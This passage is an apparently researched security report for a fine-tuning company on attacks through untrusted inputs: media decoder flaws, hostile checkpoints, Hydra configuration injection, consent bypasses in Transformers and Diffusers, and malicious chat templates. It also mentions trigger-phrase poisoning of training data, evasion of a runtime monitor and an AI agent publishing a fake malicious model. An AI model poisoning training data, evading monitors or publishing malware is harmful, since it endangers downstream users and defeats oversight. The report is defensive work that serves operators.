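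According to Wiz's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, the same fix also corrected a second fault, in which an animated GIF could place a frame outside the canvas and make torchvision write out of bounds. The NVD entry does not mention this, though out-of-bounds writes are generally more dangerous than reads. torchvision's developers merged the fix in June, a month before the CVE appeared, but Debian continued to list the torchvision packages in three of its releases as vulnerable. TensorFlow's maintainers consider GIF a safe format, but their judgement covers TensorFlow's own decoder, and the faulty code was in torchvision.

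A more serious case involved HEIC, the default format for iPhone photos. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), who work for the security company Hacktron, describe how they used HEIC files to get from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code in under 72 hours. The forum ran on Discourse, which normally checked uploaded pictures with a small tool that could not read HEIC. Discourse sent HEIC files to ImageMagick, an image-conversion program, which opened them with a library called libheif.

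The team used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to inspect the copy of libheif in the forum software, Discourse. The copy came from Debian, and the model found that it lacked some fixes. libheif's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier without describing the change as a security fix, which may be why Debian had not adopted it. The team used a crafted picture to take control of the forum. A separate flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and they proved their access by opening a harmless code change in OpenAI's main repository. OpenAI fixed its side the same day. Discourse had a fix two days later and also began to sandbox its image processing.

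The retailer in the running example may well send HEIC photographs from a phone. According to PyTorch's *decode_heic*, torchvision reads HEIC only if an engineer has installed an extra package. A test log posted by NicolasHug, a torchvision maintainer, shows that this package includes libheif. An engineer would probably install the package the first time a customer's photographs failed to load.

Hacktron then looked for the same weakness elsewhere, and its *HEIF Heist* reports running code through image uploads at Slack and Meta and on the web framework Next.js. The attacks required knowing the exact version of libheif and building pictures to match, and some succeeded only after thousands of uploads. Using a frontier AI model, the researchers went from first probe to running code in one to three days. A training pipeline would be slower to probe, because a customer may learn only that a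 job failed, but a single training file can contain thousands of pictures.

PyTorch has deprecated torchvision's image decoders in favour of TorchCodec, a newer library that relies on FFmpeg for video and sound. Companies that migrate will avoid torchvision's known flaws but will depend on code that has been in use for less time.

### Video and sound

FFmpeg is a media library that much video software uses, including many tools that prepare training data. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a lossless format for video editing, that let an attacker write data of their choice past the end of the memory allocated for colour. Video usually stores colour at half the height of brightness. FFmpeg allocated rows for colour by halving the height of the whole frame, but the decoder halved the height of each horizontal slice separately and rounded up. The file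 sets the slice height, and an odd height made the decoder write one row too many.

Standard FFmpeg builds included the MagicYUV decoder, and the video file determines which decoder FFmpeg uses, so programs using those builds were exposed even though hardly any retailer would send MagicYUV video. Anyone who could get a 50-kilobyte video to such a program could trigger the decoder's flaw. The flaw had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, according to InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026).

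JFrog used the flaw to run commands on Jellyfin, a home media server, and Nextcloud, a file-storage system. InfoQ's report omits that JFrog had turned off address space layout randomisation in its Jellyfin demonstration. This standard Linux protection puts a program's memory in a different place each time it runs, and the attack fails when the protection is on. JFrog expects that a second flaw that leaks memory addresses could be used to get around it, but has not demonstrated this.

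JFrog also tested vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and crashed it in all three attempts. Its method for running code did not work against a version of FFmpeg common in Python programs, because the data it needed to overwrite was out of reach. JFrog says Hugging Face's Datasets library, OpenCV and NVIDIA DALI, which loads training data using GPUs, may also be exposed, but vLLM was the only AI program on which it confirmed the crash. Its evidence suggests that an attacker could crash a training pipeline, but doesn't show that they could take it over.

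A crash may be better for an operator than silent memory corruption. When Jellyfin processed the malicious video without JFrog's full attack, it corrupted its own memory, reported no error and kept running. A data-loading worker that did the same could damage the examples it handled next, and the operator would find nothing in the logs linking the damage to the video.

Since April 2026, AI models have found many older flaws in FFmpeg. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found one in the decoder for H.264, one of the most widely used video formats. H.264 divides frames into slices. FFmpeg recorded which slice owned each part of the frame in a table of 16-bit numbers and used the largest such number, 65,535, to mean "no owner". A frame with enough slices contained a real slice with that number, so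 the decoder treated space outside the frame as part of the picture and wrote there.

The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and the researchers think it would be hard to exploit. It dates from 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, although FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. Several hundred runs of the model over FFmpeg's code cost about $10,000 and found more flaws in how it handles several formats.

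Some later discoveries are simpler. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A*, an 83-byte file in the obscure Dirac video format makes FFmpeg write 18,432 bytes of zeros past the end of a buffer. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W* describes an out-of-bounds write in code that handles an old audio format. AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, reported 21 more FFmpeg problems in August 2026, including two that leak memory and one that makes FFmpeg run forever.

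Many of these faults are old, so the surge probably happened because searching for them became easier. Operators still have to patch faster than before, because attackers can run the same searches.

### Tokenizer files

Text needs no such decoder, but the tokenizer has its own files. Many models use SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google. C++ code parses its binary model file, which contains the text pieces the tokenizer knows, a score for each piece, and rules for tidying text before splitting it, such as turning full-width letters into ordinary ones.

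Other models come with a tokenizer.json file, in the format used by Hugging Face's Tokenizers library. This text file holds the vocabulary, the rules for merging short pieces into longer ones, the special tokens and the patterns for splitting text. The library is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but its standard builds have used a C library to match the patterns.

In January 2026, Google disclosed a memory flaw in SentencePiece versions before 0.2.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) attributes it to a model file "which is not created in the normal training procedure", so someone has to construct the file deliberately. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1260* rates the flaw as important and lists a crash, leaked memory and possibly execution of the attacker's code as consequences. Two of Red Hat's AI products used the vulnerable library.

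The model publisher controls the tokenizer file, and a retailer's captions cannot change it. Even if the company trained a new tokenizer on the retailer's captions, SentencePiece would write the file, and the captions would affect only its vocabulary and scores. A customer could supply a hostile tokenizer file only if the service let customers bring their own models.

A malicious publisher usually has easier methods than the SentencePiece flaw, such as a pickle file or custom Python code, so the flaw matters most to companies that block those methods. A company that accepts only safetensors weights and refuses custom code still has to open the tokenizer file, and may not think of it as risky.

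If a tokenizer's splitting patterns are badly written, certain strings can take enormously longer to process because the software tries a huge number of ways to match them. A customer who found such a string could stall the tokenizer with an ordinary text file, though a time limit on each example would contain the damage.

### Memory-safe decoders or re-encoding?

InfoQ reports that after PixelSmash, developers in online forums called for replacing old C code with memory-safe alternatives. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks each access to memory, so most of the flaws above would have produced an error message or a clean stop. But Rust lets programmers turn off some checks in sections marked "unsafe", and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that their model found a memory-corruption flaw in such a section of a widely used program for running virtual machines. Fast decoders often contain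 unsafe sections too.

Programs written in memory-safe languages can still hang. The NumPy flaw of 2017 was in ordinary Python, which is memory-safe, yet a crafted sound file could stall the program. The flaw could not have given an attacker a shell, though, so switching to memory-safe decoders would still be worthwhile. Good ones exist for common image formats, but the practical obstacle is that FFmpeg handles hundreds of video and audio formats, and nobody has rewritten most of them.

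A company could instead re-encode every incoming file before training, but the converter still has to open the original, and the attack on OpenAI's forum came through the conversion step. Re-encoding protects the training job only if the converter runs somewhere else, with access to little besides the files it converts.

An easier measure is to accept only the formats the company expects and to build or configure the decoders to match. JFrog found that Plex, another media server, builds FFmpeg with only a short list of decoders, and calls this the only effective defence it observed. It would have stopped PixelSmash. For still pictures, the company can similarly call the JPEG decoder directly and reject whatever it cannot read, instead of letting the library choose a decoder from the file's first bytes.

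| Problem | Memory-safe decoder | Accepting only expected formats | Re-encoding on a separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchvision GIF read | Raises an error | Avoids it, if the company needs no GIFs | Confines it to the converter |
| FFmpeg MagicYUV write | Raises an error | Avoids it | Confines it to the converter |
| FFmpeg H.264 write | Raises an error | No help, since ordinary video uses H.264 | Confines it to the converter |
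| File that makes a decoder run forever | No help | Helps only with unusual formats | Stalls the converter, which a time limit can stop |
| Picture that looks different in a viewer | No help | Little help | Solves it, if reviewers look at the converted copy |

Restricting formats is the obvious first step for the fine-tuning company, because it takes an afternoon and most customers send JPEGs. Re-encoding takes more work but protects against undiscovered flaws in the formats the company still accepts. An attacker who takes over the converter can still alter any other pictures passing through it, so one customer's files should not share a converter with another's.

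## What can a third-party checkpoint do when it is loaded?

Some checkpoint formats let a malicious file run code when it is loaded, because the files contain instructions that the loader is meant to follow. A malicious image can do this only if the decoder has a flaw. Other checkpoint formats hold little except numbers. The publisher controls every byte of the file either way, so the danger depends on the format and on how the company's program opens it.

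### What each format can carry

A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's guide, one file is a pickle that describes the saved objects, and separate files hold the numbers. A pickle is a short program for a simple interpreter built into Python. Most of its instructions create lists, dictionaries and text, but one looks up a Python function by name and another calls it with arguments from the file. Ordinary checkpoints use these two instructions to rebuild tensors. A hostile checkpoint can use them to start another program during loading, before the training script receives any weights.

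TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a computation graph along with the weights. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that a saved model can carry, some of which access files or send network messages. They used 20 of these functions to build four attacks, including one that leaked a file and one that gave the attacker a shell. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanning tool ModelScan detected none of the four. The attacks run when the victim uses the model to make predictions, so a test that only loads the file would miss them.

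A Keras file contains the model's weights and a text description of its layers. One layer type, Lambda, can wrap any Python expression, which Keras stores in the file as compiled code. Keras's safe mode exists mainly to block these layers.

A safetensors file begins with a short text header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and can also include free-form notes. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function.

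| Format | What the publisher controls | What the company controls | When a hostile file can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch pickle, unrestricted | Functions to call, and all numbers | Whether to open it | During loading |
| PyTorch pickle, weights-only | Numbers, shapes and a few simple objects | The model's code and any additions to the allow-list | During loading, through a flaw in the loader |
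| TensorFlow SavedModel | The graph and all numbers | Whether and where to run it | When the graph runs |
| TensorFlow training checkpoint | Values of the model's variables | The model's code | When that code uses a value unsafely |
| Keras file | Layers, their settings and all numbers, sometimes with code | Safe mode, and which custom classes to allow | During loading or use |
| Safetensors | Numbers, names, shapes and header notes | The model's code | When that code uses a value unsafely |

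Safetensors protects only the weights file. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) reports that Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, copied one kind of Python file from a repository to disk before asking for the user's consent, but did not run the file without consent.

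GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, puts the chat template inside the weights file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five GGUF models with malicious templates, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two also had Windows malware attached after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF models never read that part of the file, so the malware did nothing until a user ran a command that the template had added to the model's replies.

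### Weights-only loading

PyTorch's weights-only mode still reads the pickle, but with a restricted interpreter. Python's normal interpreter imports whatever function the file names. The restricted one looks up the name in a fixed table and stops with an error if the name isn't there. According to a comment in PyTorch's source code, the table holds tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few simple containers. Some instructions also work only on certain objects, such as the one that appends an item, which works only on lists.

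Users can add to the allow-list. When the loader rejects a file, the error message names the blocked function or class and suggests either allowing it or turning the restriction off. It warns users to do either only if they trust the source. Engineers will see this message often. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* tested weights-only mode on 334 pickle-based models and found that it blocked all 59 malicious ones but also 117 of the 275 harmless ones (42.5%). PyTorch's guide recommends turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object.

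The loader has also had two serious flaws, both of which Ji'an Zhou reported. The first, CVE-2025-32434, affected every version up to 2.5.1 and let a checkpoint run commands despite the restriction. OSV lists 2.6.0 as the fixed version. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* found that the attack took effect when a program ran the loaded model. The attack was usable for only part of one of the paper's four attack scenarios, so the flaw may be more limited than its "critical" rating suggests.

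The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, corrupted memory, which an attacker could potentially use to run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) attributes it to two missing checks. The loader did not check that an object was a dictionary before following instructions to fill it as one, or that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the archive. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in trixie as vulnerable, so a company using that package has the first fix but not the second.

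An allow-list limits which functions a file can call, but the interpreter still has to handle every remaining instruction correctly, in whatever order the attacker puts them. The second flaw was an error in this handling, so exploiting it didn't require calling a forbidden function. Attackers can therefore still target a restricted parser for a complex format. A safetensors loader has much less to check. For example, a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes, and the loader can reject the file if the header gives any other length.

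PyTorch's guide now acknowledges that weights-only loading does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption "might still be possible". Weights-only loading applies only to PyTorch's main loading function. DepScope, which collects bug records, lists an open report of memory corruption in a separate function that loads models in another format.

### When the values are the problem

A checkpoint can load correctly and still make trusted code do something harmful. TensorFlow's security policy gives the example of a program that stores text in a variable and uses that text to build a file path. Loading a checkpoint replaces the variable's value, so whoever made the checkpoint chooses which file the program reads or writes, even if the company's engineers wrote all of the program's code.

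Suppose the company's training script keeps the location of its output folder in such a variable. A hostile checkpoint could change the location so that the output overwrites another customer's files, if the job has permission to write there. Keeping paths out of checkpoints prevents this. Using safetensors would too, because its tensors hold only numbers, unless the script read the path from the header notes.

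PyTorch's guide describes a similar problem. A checkpoint can contain a list of positions and a list of values, from which the company's code builds a sparse tensor. If a position lies outside the tensor, later operations may read or write outside their memory. Switching to safetensors does not help, because the positions are ordinary numbers and safetensors would load them unchanged. The EditDistance flaw in TensorFlow had the same cause, but there the positions came with the training labels. Few language or vision-language models store positions this way, but a company that accepts unusual architectures should check the positions before use.

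### Six flaws in formats that promised safety

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* examines Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for scikit-learn models, because both are presented as secure even though they save a complete model, which is harder to protect than weights alone. It reports six previously unknown flaws, found by reading the code, each of which let an attacker run code of their choice through a model file.

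Both products store a model's structure as JSON, a plain-text data format. JSON cannot run anything, but the loader turns the text into Python objects, and the file specifies which objects to create. In the first Keras flaw, a file could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then found that one of Keras's own functions turned safe mode off. A file could call that function first, then load a second, unrestricted model. The third flaw was that Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files.

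In two of the Skops flaws, Skops showed the user one name from the file for review but used a different one when loading, so a user could approve a harmless-looking integer type and get something else. The third flaw was in the tool that writes a model's description page. If the file was not a valid ZIP archive, the tool fell back without warning to a loader that runs pickles.

The developers fixed all six, but old versions remain in use. The researchers found that several Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer Keras 3 releases.

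With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers also uploaded their six attacks to the hub, undisguised, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three "Unsafe" and gave one no final label because a scanner never finished. It labelled the other two, both Skops files, "Safe", although none of its scanners supported that format. It also gave an "Unsafe" label to a harmless Keras model with a Lambda layer that did nothing. Hugging Face's own pickle scanner relied on file extensions, so it recognised a malicious pickle with a .pt extension but ignored the same file with a .skops extension.

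Of the 53 people the study surveyed, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with such scanners. Some security tools also encourage too much confidence. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for risky habits, has a rule, *B614*, that calls weights-only loading a "safe" alternative and says that it loads only tensors. PyTorch's documentation is more cautious on both points.

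The study left testing safetensors for future work, so the case for the format rests on its simple design and not on the study's results.

### Watching what a model does

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, by much the same team, introduces RE-MOAT, a tool that runs the model instead of scanning it. RE-MOAT records the model's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, contacts a server or starts another program. Models in the same framework behave very similarly, so the researchers could list the expected actions in advance and treat anything else as suspicious. The list covered PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow with only 27 distinct entries.

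RE-MOAT caught all 31 test attacks, including four from Zhu and colleagues and four that used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. It raised no false alarms on the 334 models in the comparison. However, the researchers had reclassified 21 of those models from malicious to harmless, mostly files that only printed a message. Under the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files.

For a fine-tuning company, the main gap in the published lists is that they cover loading and prediction but not training. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst needs one or two days to add loading and prediction for a new framework, so adding training is probably feasible. The survey of Hugging Face files found 23 malicious models but observed only loading. It would have missed models that attack after loading, as Zhu and colleagues' models do, so the true number may be higher.

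TensorFlow's maintainers say there are no good ways to detect malicious models. RE-MOAT, a monitoring tool, is evidence that detection can work, at least against attackers who are not trying to evade it. It has no defence against a model that detects the monitoring and behaves normally, so a sandbox is still necessary.

### Checkpoints from fine-tuning customers

Fine-tuning customers can also supply model files. The smallest are adapters, which change a model's behaviour without replacing its weights. LoRA, a common method, adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weight matrix. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million), a rank-16 adapter needs two matrices of 4,096 by 16, or 131,072 numbers in total.

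Whoever uploads an adapter chooses its weights and rank. If the file is in safetensors format, the company can check every tensor name and shape against its own copy of the base model and reject a rank large enough to exhaust the GPU's memory. Some older adapters are pickle files, which can run arbitrary code when loaded. A service that accepts them takes that risk even though an adapter needs to contain only a few matrices.

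Resuming a job is riskier because a training checkpoint contains more than weights. Hugging Face's trainer normally saves the weights as safetensors but saves the optimizer and random-number generator states in pickle-based files. OSV's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe torch.load() in Trainer Checkpoint Loading in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes a flaw in which the trainer loaded the random-number state without requesting PyTorch's weights-only mode. A company that inspected only the weights would have missed a malicious random-number state file.

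PyTorch 2.6 and later use weights-only mode by default, so this omission matters mainly with older versions. The record's severity score is 6.5 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker needs no account on the machine but does need a user to load the malicious checkpoint. A service that resumed jobs from customers' uploads would load it for the attacker. The company can avoid the problem by keeping the saved state in its own storage, where customers cannot edit it, and customers lose nothing by it.

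The same omission affected LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool with a web interface. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-53002 Detail*, an attacker could run code on the host by entering the path of a malicious checkpoint in the interface. The tool loaded the checkpoint's value head file, which holds an extra output layer that some training methods use, without safeguards. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53002* adds that the tool required only PyTorch 2.0 or later, so a fresh installation could still have PyTorch's old, unsafe default.

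Some customers want to upload an entire model. Under TensorFlow's policy, operators should assume that any tenant who supplies a model, graph or checkpoint can run code inside the service, and they are responsible for isolating tenants from each other. If the company accepts only safetensors files for architectures it already supports, it can run its own model code, and the customer supplies only numbers and header text. A customer with a pickle file can convert it before uploading, so the company never has to open it.

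## How can a configuration file run code?

A configuration file can run code if the program that reads it treats some of the text as a function name and calls that function. Safe weight formats don't prevent this, because to use the weights a program must first build the network, usually from a text description that the model's publisher wrote.

For a common architecture, the library already contains the model class and needs little from the configuration file except numbers, such as how many layers the network has. Research code is less uniform because a model may combine interchangeable parts, each with its own settings. Many developers therefore store each part's class name and arguments in the file and use a helper that imports and calls whatever the file names.

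### From a name to a function call

Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains, has a popular helper of this kind. In each entry, the `_target_` field gives the class name and the other fields give the arguments. An example in Hydra's documentation describes an optimizer, the part of a training program that updates the weights. The target is `my_app.Optimizer`, the algorithm is SGD and the learning rate is 0.01. Hydra imports the module `my_app`, looks up `Optimizer` inside it, and calls it with the algorithm and learning rate. An engineer can switch to another optimizer by editing the file, without changing the program.

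Python calls classes and functions the same way, though, and Hydra's helper accepts both. In another example from the documentation, the target is Python's built-in `len`, the argument is a list of three numbers, and Hydra returns the list's length, 3. The helper calls `len` even though it is not a class and has nothing to do with the application.

Python has a built-in function that runs text as a program, and its standard library has functions that start other programs. Anyone who can write the configuration file can name one of these functions in the target field and choose its arguments. Hydra also builds nested entries by default, so the dangerous name can be deep inside an entry that otherwise describes an ordinary model.

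This becomes a vulnerability when a library gives Hydra a configuration file that came with a downloaded model, but it matters little when engineers write the file themselves.

### NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

In January 2026 Unit 42 reported that three open-source libraries could be made to run code through the target field of a configuration. The libraries were NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building and training AI models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which supports models that forecast time series such as sales figures; and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, which converts images to and from tokens. The developers of all three expected the target field to contain only their own classes, but the code didn't enforce this. For each library, Unit 42 made a test file that ran code when a user loaded the model.

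A NeMo model is an archive containing weights and a settings file. NeMo passed the settings to Hydra without checking them, before it started building the model. The flaw seems to date from 2020 or earlier. PyTorch's warnings and weights-only loading gave users some protection from the pickle files in NeMo archives, but the settings file had no warning or restriction.

Uni2TS loads only safetensors weights and takes its settings from the `config.json` file in the model's repository. Hugging Face's core libraries normally accept only simple values from this file and pass them to classes fixed in the code. But Hugging Face also lets outside developers register a function that converts a particular setting before the model receives it. Few libraries use this feature, but Uni2TS registered a function that called Hydra.

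FlexTok also loads only safetensors weights, but an attacker could put malicious settings inside the weights file itself. The notes in a safetensors header must be plain text, and FlexTok's settings included lists, so the developers stored the settings as Python expressions. They decoded these with a restricted Python function that cannot run code, although a hostile expression can crash it or use up memory. They then passed the decoded settings to Hydra, so malicious settings could still run code.

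More than 700 models on Hugging Face were in NeMo's format in January 2026, including some of the hub's most popular. The Salesforce models that need Uni2TS had hundreds of thousands of downloads. Only EPFL's own models used FlexTok, and they had tens of thousands of downloads. In October 2025 Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on the hub, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Unit 42 does not report how many of those give Hydra a downloaded file, so the number with this weakness could be between three and about 50.

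As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious model that used these flaws. An attack would have been easy to disguise because many people publish modified versions of popular models, and an attacker could publish one with a single malicious entry added to its settings. Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe, and its site did not make their metadata easy to inspect.

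### Why matching names fails

Unit 42 notified the three teams in April 2025. The FlexTok researchers fixed their code that June, and Salesforce released its fix on 31 July. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in NeMo 2.3.2. The flaws in NeMo (CVE-2025-23304) and Uni2TS (CVE-2026-22584) are both rated high severity. All three libraries now check the target against an allow-list of names. Hydra's developers instead added a block-list, which rejects particular dangerous functions.

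A block-list of names fails because a Python function can have many names. If `my_app` imports Python's `math` module, then `math.sqrt` can also be called as `my_app.math.sqrt`, which a block-list containing only `math.sqrt` would miss. Most modules import others, so nobody can realistically list every name for a dangerous function. Unit 42 considered Hydra's block-list trivial to evade.

An allow-list of prefixes accepts only names that start with, for example, `my_app`. This is much stricter, but it also accepts `my_app.math.sqrt`. NeMo therefore imports each object whose name passes the prefix test, then checks whether it is a subclass of an expected class and whether it comes from an expected module. Python records where a function comes from, so `my_app.math.sqrt` is still identified as part of `math`. The prefix test comes first because importing a Python module runs its code, and the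 test limits which modules a hostile file can make NeMo import.

The table compares the three checks for a library called `my_app`.

| What the target field refers to | Block-list of names | Allow-list of prefixes | Prefixes, then a check on the imported object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the library's model classes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A dangerous function under its usual name | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
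| The same function, reached through a standard Python module | Usually accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The same function, reached through a `my_app` module | Usually accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| One of the library's own functions that does harm with hostile arguments | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, unless it permits only certain classes |

The Keras model file that called one of Keras's own functions to turn off safe mode belongs in the last row. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* similarly warns that approving a function means trusting whatever it can do with the arguments in the file.

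### Hydra's CVE

Hydra released its block-list in version 1.3.4. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026), published on 21 August, covers the flaw in earlier versions. It lists configuration files, command-line overrides and model metadata as routes through which an attacker can reach the helper. NVD had not scored the flaw when it published the entry, but Red Hat's *Arbitrary code execution via untrusted configuration* (2026) rates its severity high.

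NVD describes the issue as fixed in 1.3.4, but Hydra's documentation says the block-list is incomplete and tells users of 1.3 to load only configurations they trust. A company that relies on a vulnerability scanner would see the alert disappear after upgrading, even if one of its programs still used Hydra to load configurations from strangers.

Hydra's developers are replacing the block-list with an allow-list. Version 1.4, which the documentation lists as a release candidate, accepts an allow-list and warns when a program doesn't provide one. Version 1.5 will remove the block-list and require programs to either provide an allow-list or explicitly turn the checks off. The allow-list has to come from trusted code, because an attacker who could set it in a configuration file could allow any function.

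Hydra blocks some functions even if a programmer approves them. According to its *Restricted targets*, these include `str.format`, Python's ordinary method for inserting values into text. Instructions in the text can move from one object to another and reach the internal data of functions in the running program.

### Repositories with their own Python code

A model repository can also include Python files, and its `config.json` can specify which of them defines the model. The fake Llama model that an AI agent published in November 2026 used this feature, as ThreatRoundup explains. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run a repository's Python files only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Many companies' policies rely on leaving it off.

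Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, found that several of NeMo's importers for Hugging Face models had the switch that lets a model's own code run permanently set to true, so importing a model ran any Python code that came with it. Cherny reported this in September 2025, and NVIDIA disclosed it in February 2026 as CVE-2025-33236. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists NeMo versions before 2.6.1 as vulnerable in *CVE-2025-33236* (2026).

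After the Hydra flaw was fixed in NeMo 2.3.2, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned in June 2026 of three more high-severity NeMo flaws, including one that let an attacker with a low-privilege account inject code. In July, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw in how NeMo reads checkpoints.

Hugging Face's own libraries also ran code without consent. In CVE-2026-4372, Transformers copied every field of `config.json` into its internal settings, including fields meant only for its own use. One of these selects the code for attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. If this field named a repository of ready-made operator kernels on the hub, Transformers downloaded and imported that repository without asking. A publisher who filled in the field could run code on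 the machine of anyone who loaded the model, even with the consent switch off.

*One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, which found the flaw, shows that Transformers' developers had partly anticipated the problem. The library removed the internal field when saving a configuration. When loading one, it replaced the public version of the field with the user's choice. But the flaw remained because the library did not filter the internal field on loading.

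Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in about six months. This overstates the exposure, because the attack also required kernels, an optional package with about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security says that GPU servers, the most valuable targets, are the most likely to have kernels installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while Pluto Security traces the vulnerable code to 4.56.0, released in August 2025.

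Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 in March 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the new version keeps attacker-controlled values away from the kernel loader and asks for consent before loading untrusted kernels. Nearly three months later, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. Pluto Security attributes this to release notes that gave the fix little prominence.

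Transformers 5.2.0 had a more direct version of the mistake that Hydra's developers warn about. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how the loader for the LightGlue model read the value of the consent switch from the downloaded `config.json` and used it when loading a nested part of the model. The publisher could therefore consent on behalf of a user who had refused.

### When the check and the loading happen in different places

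Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced its 2026 flaws to a single design decision, which was to check for custom code while downloading a repository but load that code in a later step. Any file that the check missed but the loader recognised would run without the user's consent.

In CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loader worked out file names differently. When a user hadn't asked for custom code, the loader still turned the missing setting into a file name and ran that file if the repository contained it.

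CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in Diffusers, which fetched and checked the configuration, then requested everything else separately. If the publisher changed the repository between the two requests, Diffusers loaded code it had never checked. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first or forced download. However, the publisher of a popular model could keep adding and removing the malicious version until some downloads fell into the gap.

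CVE-2026-44513 covers three further variants. In one, loading a model from a local folder skipped the download step, which included the consent check, so custom code in the folder ran without consent. A company that kept a private copy of a model as a precaution therefore lost the check if it used an old version of Diffusers. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), version 0.38.0 moved the check to the function that all custom code must pass through.

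Zaban and Shani also found a timing problem in Transformers that affects users who consent to running the code. In some cases, Transformers fetched the Python file separately, without requiring it to come from the same commit as the configuration, so the code could change after the user had reviewed it. Transformers printed a warning but ran the new file anyway. Pinning the model to a commit should fix the timing problems in both libraries.

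The Transformers flaw that copies a Python file to disk before asking for consent affects versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, and CERT/CC had reported no patch as of 1 September 2026. The file stays in the cache even if the user refuses, and CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might run it. A fine-tuning company that reuses one cache for many jobs should therefore clear it between jobs.

### Chat templates

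A chat template is also a small program. Publishers usually write it in Jinja, a templating language, and a template engine evaluates it every time the software formats a conversation. Templates can contain loops and conditions, and they can look up the attributes of the values they receive. These lookups are risky because in Python a chain of attributes can lead from an ordinary value to functions that run commands. Hydra's ban on text formatting addresses the same problem.

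Jinja has a restricted mode that blocks such chains, and Transformers uses it. A program that evaluates templates without the restriction lets the template's author run code. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, evaluated templates this way until 2024 (CVE-2024-34359). Researchers have found ways out of the restricted mode more than once, so that mode needs updates like any other parser. Templates can also arrive with data, as one did in the dataset that intruders used to get into Hugging Face in July 2026.

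The templates in the five malicious GGUF models escaped the engine, but a template can do harm without escaping. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a scan of every public repository on the hub found these models. GGUF files were in 226,310 of the repositories, and about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

A hostile template can also alter the data a fine-tuning company trains on. Training software often applies the model's template to the customer's conversations, so the model's publisher could add a sentence or a trigger phrase to every example. The customer's file would look clean before and after the job. Reading a few formatted examples would reveal a crude attack, but a template can contain conditions that change only the conversations mentioning a particular word.

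### Who writes the configuration in a fine-tuning service?

The publisher of the base model writes `config.json`, the tokenizer files and the chat template. The company writes the training configuration and is supposed to control the consent switch. The retailer's influence depends on how the company handles the settings in its order form.

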